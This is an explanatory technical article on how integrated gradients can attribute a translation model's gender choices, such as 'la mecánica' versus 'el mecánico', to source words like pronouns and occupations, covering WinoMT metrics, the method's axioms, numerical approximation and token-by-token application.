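# Integrated gradients and gendered translation: finding which source words drive the choice

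## Why must a translation model choose a gender, and what could drive the choice?

Languages differ in how often a speaker must mark a person's gender. A machine translation system therefore often has to mark a gender in the target (the translation) that the source (the text to be translated) marks only once or not at all. To look for the source words behind these choices, researchers have used methods such as integrated gradients, which scores how much each input word contributed to a model's output.

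In the sentence "The mechanic fixed the problem for the editor and she charged a thousand dollars," neither "mechanic" nor "editor" is marked for gender, and the reader learns that the mechanic is a woman only from the tenth word, "she". A Spanish translator needs to know this from the first word, because the translation opens with *la mecánica* for a woman and *el mecánico* for a man. Spanish speakers also usually drop the subject pronoun (*y cobró mil dólares*, "and charged a thousand dollars"), so the article and the noun ending may be the only signs of the mechanic's gender. German requires the same choice, between *die Mechanikerin* and *der Mechaniker*.

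"She" and "the mechanic" refer to the same person, a relation linguists call coreference. Grammar alone would allow "she" to be the editor, but readers know that whoever does the repair sends the bill, so they take "she" to be the mechanic. That makes "she" a gender cue, a source word that decides the mechanic's gender. The editor has no such cue, but the Spanish translator must still choose *editor* or *editora*.

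### How languages mark gender

In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) sort languages into three groups. Genderless languages such as Turkish and Finnish mark gender only in a few word pairs, mostly for kin (Finnish *sisko*, "sister", and *veli*, "brother"). Notional gender languages such as English and Danish also have gendered pronouns. In grammatical gender languages such as Spanish and Arabic, every noun belongs to a class, and articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs must agree with it. "She is a good friend" has one gendered word in English and none in Turkish (*O iyi bir arkadaş*), while the Spanish *una buena amiga* marks the friend's gender in all three words.

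The groups are rough. Basque is genderless but has separate words for a female schoolteacher (*andereño*) and a male one (*maisu*). German and French have grammatical gender, but German *das Kind* ("the child") is the same for a boy and a girl, and the contracted French article *l'* doesn't show gender, as *le* or *la* would. So whether a translator has to choose a gender depends on the word as well as the language.

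### Three situations that call for different standards

Where a pronoun settles the gender, as with the mechanic, a translation can be right or wrong.

Many source sentences don't indicate a person's gender. In Spanish, "The professor helped the kid" could become *profesor* or *profesora*, *niño* or *niña*, and no single translation is correct. Human translators face the same problem. Savoldi and colleagues recall the cook in Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, whose gender is never stated. Translators into five languages made the cook a man or a woman. In such cases, an evaluator can only count how often a system chooses each gender. Rewording can sometimes avoid the choice, as in German *Menschen in Rente* ("people in retirement") for "pensioners". *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tested five open-weight language models on neutral wording and found that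 the models could recognise when it was appropriate but did not produce it consistently.

A model may also have to choose a gender when it translates a neutral pronoun into a language with gendered ones. *Translate With Care* (2025) explains that Turkish *o* and Finnish *hän* are used for people of any gender. An English translator usually writes "he" or "she". *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reports that in February 2025, DeepL and Google Translate translated two Finnish sentences that both begin with *hän* as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The source pronoun was the same, so the difference must have come from the occupations.

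### How a model arrives at a gendered word

A translation model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token in all later calculation. To write the next token, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. For any two candidates, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

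p(*la*) / p(*el*) = exp(logit of *la* − logit of *el*)

If the logit of *la* is 1 higher than that of *el*, *la* is about 2.7 times as probable. The program that runs the model then selects a token, appends it to the prefix (the part of the translation already written) and repeats the calculation.

The way a model selects each word from its probabilities affects how often it produces each gender. Suppose it gives *el* 55% and *la* 45% in each of a thousand similar sentences. Sampling at random from those probabilities would produce about 450 feminine articles, while always taking the likelier token would produce none. Beam search, a common procedure that keeps only the few most probable partial translations, also tends to favour the likelier article. The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues cites Roberts and colleagues (2020), who found that beam search, unlike random sampling, favours the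 more frequent masculine pronouns.

Most translation models use one of two designs. An encoder-decoder model has one part that processes the whole source sentence and another that uses the result to write the translation. Dedicated translation systems such as OPUS-MT and NLLB-200 have this design, as do Flan-T5 and mT0, the two general instruction-following models that Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) studied in *A Tale of Pronouns*. A decoder-only model, the design of most current large language models, processes the source sentence and the translation as one sequence, with the source in the prompt and the translation after it. In both designs, the model has access to "she" before it writes the first Spanish word, even though "she" comes late in the English sentence.

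### What could push the choice one way

Ideally, the pronoun would determine the mechanic's gender in the translation, but models may not rely on it, and the occupation word competes with it. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, gave ChatGPT a sentence about a cook who makes soup for the housekeeper "because he helped clean the room". ChatGPT translated "the housekeeper" into Italian as the feminine *la governante*, despite the pronoun "he". Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put Hungarian sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun through Google Translate and found that the occupation affected the English pronoun more than the adjectives they added.

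Adjectives do affect the choice, though. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put "pretty" before every woman's occupation and "handsome" before every man's. Google Translate's share of correct genders rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. In one of their examples, a baker referred to as "she" was translated as *el panadero*, but the "pretty baker" as *la panadera bonita*. *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021) reports that adjectives strongly influence gender in DeepL, Microsoft Translator and Google Translate, and that verbs have a weaker influence. Some context is far better evidence of gender than "pretty". In "The patient went into labour", an example from *What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, 2025), the verb phrase leaves little doubt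 about the patient's gender.

The prefix, which is the part of the translation already written, can also drive the choice. Once the model has written *la*, agreement makes *mecánica* far more likely than *mecánico*, regardless of the source sentence. The model may therefore make much of the decision when it writes the article, and a researcher who looks only at the noun may miss this.

The remaining driver is in the model rather than the source sentence. A model may have a masculine default, meaning that it tends to choose masculine forms when the source gives no feminine cue or when the model does not use the cue. The term goes back to the historian of science Londa Schiebinger, who in 2014 described running an interview with herself through a commercial translation system and finding "he" where the text was plainly about a woman. She attributed this to "he" being more common on the web.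 Savoldi and colleagues add in their survey that women spoke only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament debates. Languages such as Spanish also use masculine forms for mixed groups and for people in general, which makes these forms even more frequent. Training encodes such regularities in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, where they can raise the logit of *el* independently of any particular source word.

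These drivers are hard to tell apart in a single translation. If a source sentence refers to "the nurse" as "she" and the model writes *la enfermera*, either the pronoun or the occupation could explain the feminine form.

### WinoMT, the standard test

Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT to test whether translation models follow the pronoun or the stereotype. It combines two earlier English coreference test sets, Winogender (720 sentences) and WinoBias (3,168), for a total of 3,888 template sentences. Each sentence has two people named by occupation or role and one pronoun that refers to one of them. "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful" is stereotypical by US labour statistics, and the same sentence with "he" is anti-stereotypical. People given such sentences agreed on who the pronoun meant roughly 95% of the time. However, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues caution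 that the sentences can be read in more than one way.

*Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) counts 1,584 stereotypical sentences in the set, 1,584 anti-stereotypical ones, and 720 in neither group, though authors often describe the set as half stereotypical and half anti-stereotypical. The pronoun is neutral in 240 sentences, and the rest are split almost evenly between masculine and feminine.

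Scoring needs no reference translation. A program aligns the English occupation with its counterpart in the output, and a grammatical analyser reads off the gender. Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers check samples from every system and language, and the automatic label matched theirs 87% of the time on average, against 90% agreement between the humans. The test yields three figures:

- Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the translated occupation has the correct gender.
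- ΔG (delta-G) is the F1 score for masculine referents minus the F1 score for feminine ones. F1 combines two shares: how many of the men the system rendered as masculine, and how many of its masculine forms really referred to men (likewise for women). It is high only if both are.
- ΔS (delta-S) is the F1 score on stereotypical sentences minus that on anti-stereotypical ones.

Three hypothetical systems show what the figures measure. The values are for the 3,168 sentences with a stereotype label, and F1 is in percentage points.

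| Rule the system follows | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 |
| Always the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Always the pronoun | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A masculine default raises ΔG, and reliance on occupations raises ΔS. Real systems mix the two. In 2019, Microsoft Translator had a ΔG of 0.0 and a ΔS of 30.2 in German, so it would have looked unbiased to anyone who checked only ΔG.

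In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), the analyser detected no gender in 9% to 13% of the Italian outputs of three decoder-only models, and the accuracy scores count those outputs as errors. The overall figures also add up only if nearly all the neutral-pronoun items count as errors. In that case, a system that translated every "he" and "she" correctly would score about 94%.

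### The default in recent systems

Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues measured the default by replacing the pronouns in WinoMT with "they" and counting the genders in the Italian translations. Llama 2, a general language model, produced masculine forms in 85.3% of the cases with a detectable gender. TowerInstruct, which is Llama 2 trained further on translation and following instructions, still produced them in 75.2%. The sentences still contain occupation words, so these percentages reflect both the default and any gender the model associates with each job.

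Evidence from Basque helps to separate occupational stereotypes from a masculine default. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, turned WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences. Basque has no gendered pronouns, so the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence become identical. They had 15 systems translate the sentences into Spanish, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Google Translate, and 14 of the systems also translated them into French. Every system favoured masculine forms. The proportions partly followed real employment in the Basque Country, which suggests that the occupation word has some influence. For Spanish, GPT-5 had the closest match (a correlation of 0.49). But women hold 96.5% of housekeeping jobs there, and the reported bias score for "housekeeper" implies masculine forms in about 85% of the Spanish translations.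 Of the two, only a masculine default can explain that. Nurse was the only occupation that several models translated mostly with feminine forms.

*ConGA* (2026) also reports that, when translating from English, the two language models it evaluated made people of unstated gender masculine far more often than feminine. But the relative influence of the drivers varies with the language pair and the word. ChatGPT made "housekeeper" feminine in Italian even though the English source used "he". In translations from Basque to Spanish, the word mostly became masculine when the source didn't indicate gender.

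## How do integrated gradients give each input a score?

Researchers use attribution methods to separate the influence of a pronoun such as "she" from that of an occupation such as "nurse". These methods give each input token an attribution score for how much it contributed to one particular output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed one such method, integrated gradients (IG), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and applied it to image, text and chemistry models, including a translation system.

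### Why a single gradient is not enough

In a linear model, each input contributes its coefficient times its value. If the output is 3a + 2b, with a = 2 and b = 5, then a contributes 6 and b contributes 10. A neural network has no fixed coefficient for each input. The nearest equivalents are the output's partial derivatives, which together form the gradient. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay the same. Some methods use the partial derivatives as the scores. Input-times-gradient multiplies each one by the value of its input, as in the linear case.

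Both methods fail where the function has flattened. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. So f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 its slope is 0, so both methods give x a score of 0. Yet x is the only input, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

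Probabilities in a translation model flatten in the same way, because they cannot exceed 1. Suppose that only *la* and *el* are possible and the logit of *la* is 5 higher. Then *la* has a probability of 99.3%, and a small increase in the logit difference raises that probability at a rate of only 0.007 per unit. If the two articles were equally likely, the rate would be 0.25. The gradient of the probability is therefore tiny when the probability is close to 1, however much the pronoun contributed to it.

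IG avoids this problem by averaging the slopes along the whole path from a baseline to the input, then multiplying that average by the distance between them. The baseline is a reference input that stands for absent information. For text, it is often a row of embeddings filled with zeros, though this choice is debatable and affects the scores. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope of f is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

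### The formula, and why the scores add up

For input number i, the general formula is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

- F is the output to explain, a single number such as the probability of *la*.
- x is the real input and x′ the baseline. xᵢ and x′ᵢ are their values at position i.
- α runs from 0 to 1, and x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the straight line between the two. At α = 0 it is the baseline, at α = 1 the input, and at α = 0.5 it lies halfway.
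- ∂F/∂xᵢ is the partial derivative of the output with respect to input i at that point.

The integral averages this derivative over the line, so each score is a distance multiplied by an average slope. In a language model, the inputs are the numbers in the tokens' embeddings, often a thousand or more for each token. The formula scores each number separately, and a token's score is the sum of the scores in its embedding.

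The scores have a property called completeness: they sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. To see why, write g(α) for the output at the point α on the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of the contributions from all the inputs:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right side into the sum of the IG scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

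To prove completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues required F to be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0. Completeness does hold if there is a limit to how steeply F can change and if F has a gradient at almost every point of the line. Ordinary networks meet the first condition on the range of inputs that matters. They can break the second, but only in unusual cases. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two inputs are equal at every point on it.

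### A worked example: the pronoun against the occupation

Suppose a model has to choose between *la* and *el* for "the mechanic". Let L be the log-odds of the feminine article, which equal the logit of *la* minus the logit of *el*, and suppose that

L(p, o) = −1 + 3p − 2o + po

Here p stands for the pronoun cue "she" and o for the occupation cue "mechanic". Both are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. A real model is far more complicated, but the terms correspond to the drivers of gender choice. The −1 is a masculine default, which makes *el* about 2.7 times as probable as *la* when neither cue is present. The pronoun raises the log-odds by 3, and the occupation lowers them by 2. The last term, po, adds 1 only if both cues are present, as might happen if a pronoun counts for more when it has a noun to refer to.

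At the baseline, L(0, 0) = −1. At the input, L(1, 1) = −1 + 3 − 2 + 1 = 1, so *la* is about 2.7 times as probable as *el*. The scores have to add up to the change in L, which is 2.

The partial derivative with respect to p is 3 + o, and with respect to o it is −2 + p. On the straight line from baseline to input, p and o both equal α. The scores are therefore

IG of the pronoun = ∫₀¹ (3 + α) dα = 3.5

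IG of the occupation = ∫₀¹ (−2 + α) dα = −1.5

The scores sum to 2, as completeness requires. A positive score means the input pushes the translation towards the feminine, and a negative score means it pushes towards the masculine.

Input-times-gradient uses only the derivatives at the input, where p = o = 1. It gives the pronoun a score of 4 and the occupation a score of −1. These sum to 3, which is 1 more than the change in output. The excess comes from the po term, which adds 1 to the output. Input-times-gradient credits that full 1 to each cue, while IG credits half to each.

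In this example, the input-times-gradient scores of 4 and −1 correctly predict what happens when one cue is removed. Without the pronoun, L would fall from 1 to −3, a drop of 4. Without the occupation, it would rise from 1 to 2. IG's scores don't predict these changes because they are shares of a total, and a share of 3.5 need not equal the effect of deleting the word.

The masculine default gets no score. The −1 is part of L at both the baseline and the input, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The scores 3.5 and −1.5 therefore don't show that this model leans masculine before it has any cue. That is visible only in the output for the baseline.

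### The axioms

Completeness alone cannot justify giving half of po to each cue, since any other split would also add up to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a firmer reason to choose one method. They had found that experiments could not separate a badly behaved model from a bad attribution method, so they began instead with axioms, properties that they thought every good method should have:

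- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a score other than 0. The gradient violates this in the ReLU example. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of 0 for any feature that never affects the output.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that produce the same output for every input must get the same scores, however different they are inside.
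- **Linearity.** If a function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of their scores. The scores for L, for instance, are the scores for the logit of *la* minus those for the logit of *el*.
- **Symmetry.** Suppose that swapping two features never changes the output. If the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal scores.

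IG satisfies all of these. It satisfies sensitivity because a feature that matches its baseline value has a distance of 0 and so a score of 0, which leaves the whole change in output to the one feature that differs. It satisfies implementation invariance because the gradient depends only on what a network computes. Two networks from the 2017 paper show that this is a real restriction:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

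The two networks always produce the same output. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zeros, IG gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score backwards through the layers of a network, give the inputs scores that differ between the two networks.

### What the uniqueness theorem establishes

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that IG is the only method of its kind to satisfy their axioms. A "path method" collects gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and each path gives a different method. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then claimed that only the straight path preserves symmetry. Later work found a gap in each claim's argument.

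The claim about path methods relied on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 about sharing the cost of a joint project, where the total cost never falls when someone demands more and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) explain in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that a neural network's output can fall as an input grows, so negative scores have to be possible, like the occupation's score in the worked example. Paths that double back then also satisfy the four axioms, although Friedman's theorem rules them out. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their real values. Even the repaired result allows averages over many paths as well as single paths.

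The claim about symmetry fails for a simpler reason. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Lerma and Lucas construct a method that follows the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others, so it also preserves symmetry. They admit that the construction is artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

The theorem can be fixed with stronger assumptions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give four sets of conditions and prove that IG is the only method that satisfies each one. One set starts from single paths that never double back, then requires symmetry and scores that stay the same when an input's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Anyone who accepts one of these sets has to use IG, but the mathematics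 doesn't require anyone to accept them, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method. The theorems also take the baseline as given, and they do not address whether removing a high-scoring word would change the translation.

### Shapley-Shubik values: similar axioms, different scores

Shapley-Shubik values, a rival method from economics, also satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry and implementation invariance. The method starts at the baseline too, but it switches the features to their real values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. The 2017 theorem does not cover this method, but only because the method averages over several paths.

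In the worked example, averaging each word's contribution over both orders gives the same scores as IG. The pronoun contributes 3 if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, for an average of 3.5. The occupation's average is −1.5.

IG and Shapley-Shubik give different scores for the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line between them, x₂ is always three times x₁, so the output equals x₁ and a slight change in x₂ has no effect. IG therefore gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Under Shapley-Shubik, the feature that switches first doesn't change the output, because the other is still 0, and the feature that switches second gets the full 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5.

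Either answer is defensible. The output is 1 because x₁ is 1, and raising x₂ slightly would not change it, but without x₂ the output would be 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective. This could matter for gendered translation if a model needs two pieces of evidence before it writes a feminine form, such as the pronoun and something that links it to the right noun. IG might then give all the credit to the weaker piece.

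The methods also divide products differently. IG divides them in proportion to the exponents, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show, while Shapley-Shubik divides them equally. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zeros, IG gives 100/101 of the output to x₁, and Shapley-Shubik gives it half. The two methods agreed on po because both of its exponents are 1.

IG takes less computation than exact Shapley-Shubik values. Twenty tokens can be switched on in more than two quintillion orders, and even the faster ways of calculating the exact values take time that grows exponentially with the number of features, so researchers usually approximate them.

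### Replacing the integral with a sum

IG needs an approximation as well. Nobody can write down the integral for a large network, so programs compute the gradient at a limited number of points on the line and average the results. With m equal steps, the formula that Sundararajan and colleagues give is

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, 2, …, m

The approximation uses the gradient at the right-hand end of each step. With two steps in the worked example, those points are α = 0.5 and α = 1. The pronoun's derivatives there are 3.5 and 4, which average to a score of 3.75. The occupation's are −1.5 and −1, which average to −1.25. The two scores add up to 2.5, which is 0.5 more than the correct total of 2.

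| Steps | Pronoun | Occupation | Sum | Error of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.75 | −1.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 3.531 | −1.469 | 2.063 | 0.063 |
| 300 | 3.502 | −1.498 | 2.003 | 0.003 |
| Exact integral | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 0 |

The sum is always too high by 1/m, because the right-hand ends average 1/2 + 1/(2m) rather than 1/2, which makes each of the two scores too high by 1/(2m). The single-step row is identical to input-times-gradient, as it always is when the baseline is all zeros.

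For functions in general, *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper limit on the error. With equal steps, the limit is half the step width multiplied by the average rate at which the slope changes along the line. In the worked example, the total slope is 1 + 2α, which changes at a rate of 2, so the limit is exactly 1/m. A model whose gradient changes sharply needs more steps for the same accuracy. Doubling the number of steps halves the limit, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found that it also roughly halved the error of an IG variant on synthetic data.

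The accuracy of the scores also depends on where the points are placed. In the worked example, a single step would give exactly 3.5 and −1.5 if it used the midpoint of the line instead of the right-hand end. So would the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. Both methods are exact here only because the gradients change linearly along the line, but Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found that the trapezoidal rule also needed fewer points on real image networks.

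### Checking whether the steps are enough

Completeness makes the approximate scores easy to check by comparing their sum with the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. The gap is the convergence error, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to add steps if it is too large. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap equals the numerical integration error summed over all features.

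Checking all the features together has a serious limitation, because errors in individual scores can cancel out. For the function p² − o², again with both features going from 0 to 1, the exact scores are 1 and −1. Two right-endpoint steps give 1.5 and −1.5. Each score is off by 0.5, but they sum to 0, the correct total, so the check doesn't detect the errors.

Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how large this problem can be. Networks made of ReLUs and similar parts are piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each piece of the line. They found where the pieces begin and end, which let them compute IG exactly for three image classifiers. When they chose the number of steps by the usual check on the sum, the approximate scores still differed from the exact ones by 25% to 45% on average. A small convergence error is necessary for accurate scores but does not guarantee them. Their exact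 method does not work for current translation models, which contain softmax and other curved functions, so the size of the hidden error in those models is unknown.

### The settings that researchers have used

Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%. For their translation system, an older recurrent design, they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear. In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019), He, Tu and colleagues chose 300 steps after trying several numbers on their translation models.

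*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library for computing attribution scores in models that generate text. For a test of gender in Turkish-to-English translation, the researchers used enough steps to bring the convergence error below 0.05, instead of fixing the number of steps. This is a better rule than a fixed count because it adapts to the model. But 0.05 is an absolute amount, so how large an error it is depends on the size of the change to be explained. It is 2.5% of the change of 2 in the worked example, and 50% of a change of 0.1 in a probability.

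Attanasio and colleagues studied Flan-T5 and mT0 on WinoMT, using Inseq with only 16 steps. They also used 8-bit quantization, which stores a model's numbers at low precision to save memory. Each token of the translation needs its own set of scores, so a 20-token translation takes 6,000 gradient calculations at 300 steps and 320 at 16. Both savings help with their largest models, which have 11 and 13 billion parameters.

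The lower precision is probably the smaller problem. Sarti and colleagues compared 8-bit scores with full-precision ones in a different case study and found minimal discrepancies, although they checked only a few by hand. The 16 steps are harder to defend. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tried between 100 and 1,500 steps on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The error levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen converged more slowly, so they used 1,000 for it. Even their lowest setting was about six times what Attanasio and colleagues used. *XU-RS* (2026), another study of language models, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five.

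The comparison does not prove that Attanasio and colleagues' scores are inaccurate, because the models and tasks differ and 16 well-placed points can do better than 16 evenly spaced ones. But their description of the settings includes neither the convergence error nor the rule for placing the points, so a reader cannot tell how close the scores are to the true integral, and small differences between them deserve caution.

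## How is the method applied to a model that writes one token at a time?

IG explains one number at a time, such as the probability of *la*. The model writes a translation one token at a time, so researchers repeat the calculation for each token it writes. The result is a table with a row for each source token and a column for each target token.

### One column for each target token

The columns fill up from left to right:

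1. The researcher gives the model the source sentence and the prefix, which is empty at first.
2. IG moves the source embeddings from the baseline to their real values and averages the gradients of the next target token's probability along the way. The prefix stays the same throughout.
3. Every source token now has a score for this target token, and these scores form one column.
4. The researcher adds the target token to the prefix and starts again.

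He and colleagues give an example from an English-to-French Transformer, the network design behind most current translation and language models. The model translated "It has always taken place." as *Elle a toujours eu lieu.* The column totals are calculated from their scores.

| | *Elle* | *a* | *toujours* | *eu* | *lieu* | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
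| has | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| always | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| taken | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| place | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| full stop | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| **Total** | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

Completeness holds within each column, because each column explains a different output. Together, the six source tokens raise the probability of *Elle* by about 0.21 compared with a source made of zeros. Most of the high scores link a word to its translation, as with "always" and *toujours*. The exception is *eu*, for which "place" scores higher than "taken", presumably because *avoir lieu* ("to take place") is a fixed phrase.

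*Elle* is the only word here that shows gender. "It" has the highest score in that column, but "it" has no gender, so the score probably reflects the need for a subject pronoun more than the choice of *elle* over *il*. A score for the probability of a single word combines both influences, which is the reason for contrastive attribution.

### Early uses

Sundararajan and colleagues included a table of this kind in their 2017 paper. Their system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German as *Guten Morgen Damen und Herren*. For the baseline, they set the embeddings of all source tokens to zero except the markers for the start and end of the sentence. The word "and" contributed most to *und*, and "morning" contributed most to *Morgen*. They said these results made intuitive sense. That is a judgement of plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation, and it rests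 on one sentence. It also concerns alignment, or which source word each target word translates, whereas the score that matters for the mechanic's gender links "she" to *la*, which are not translations of each other.

He et al. tested the scores on a larger scale. They trained Transformers on Chinese–English, English–French and English–Japanese text, with up to 35.5 million sentence pairs, and also tested an older recurrent network. Their baseline was a row of zero embeddings as long as the source sentence. They added up each row of the table and used softmax to turn the sums into one importance value per source word. They then damaged the most important words, up to five per sentence, and measured how far the translation's BLEU score fell. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

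If the scores are faithful to what the model computes, damaging high-scoring words should hurt the translation most. For Chinese to English, damaging five words chosen by IG lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than damaging five random words, and by about 1 point more than damaging the words with the highest attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each source position. Choosing nouns, verbs and adjectives, or words that were frequent in the training data, worked only slightly better than choosing at random.

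He et al. damaged words by deleting them, setting their embeddings to zero, or replacing them with other words of the same grammatical class. The zeroing test favours IG because it moves words to the same baseline that IG uses. But IG also did best in the other two tests, so the shared baseline cannot explain the whole result.

The experiment still provides little evidence about gender. BLEU barely changes when *el mecánico* becomes *la mecánica*, and adding up each source word's row can hide a word that matters for a single choice. In the French example, "It" has the lowest overall importance of the six source tokens (0.12, against 0.22 for "always"), although it contributed most to *Elle*, so a study of gender has to use the column for the gendered token.

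### Which token carries the decision

That token is the first one where the masculine and feminine translations differ. For the mechanic, it is the article, because *la* alone can settle the noun's gender.

Suppose that N is the log-odds of *mecánica* over *mecánico*, that p stands for "she" as before, and that a stands for the article *la* in the prefix. Leaving out the occupation for simplicity, let

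N(p, a) = −1 + 3p + 6a − 3pa

Without an article, "she" raises the log-odds by 3. With *la*, the last term cancels that effect and "she" adds nothing. The prefix stays fixed, so a is 1 at both the baseline and the input. N is 5 at both, so the pronoun scores 0. The same pronoun scored 3.5 for the article in the earlier example, so a researcher who checked only the noun would wrongly conclude that "she" had no effect on the translation.

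The first differing token can come after the article. French *l'étudiant* and *l'étudiante* ("the student") share the article *l'*, so the noun is the first word to differ. If the feminine form is split into two tokens, *étudiant* and *e*, the model makes the choice one token later, between *e* and whatever follows the masculine noun. When the pronoun refers to the second person mentioned in a sentence, the prefix may already contain a gendered form for the first. In "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because she needed a desk", a Spanish model has usually written *el carpintero* before it reaches the clerk.

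This affects the main study of IG and gendered translation, in which Attanasio and colleagues searched each translation for the occupation noun, such as *mecánico*, and recorded the pronoun's score for that noun. In Spanish and German, the article before the noun has often already shown the gender, so their scores may understate how much the pronoun contributed to the choice of gender.

### Scoring the prefix as well

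A researcher can also treat the prefix as part of the input, so that its tokens receive scores. The table then gains a second block, with a row for each target token. That block is triangular, because a token can influence only the tokens after it.

Scoring the prefix also changes the scores of the source words. In the example, the path now starts with both the pronoun and the article blank, where N is −1, and ends at 5. The change to explain is 6:

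IG of the pronoun = ∫₀¹ (3 − 3α) dα = 1.5

IG of the article = ∫₀¹ (6 − 3α) dα = 4.5

The pronoun's score has gone from 0 to 1.5, although the model and the sentence are the same. Both scores are correct, because the 0 means that "she" adds nothing once *la* is in the prefix, while the 1.5 is a share of the change from a blank source and a blank prefix. Two studies can therefore be compared only if they treated the prefix the same way.

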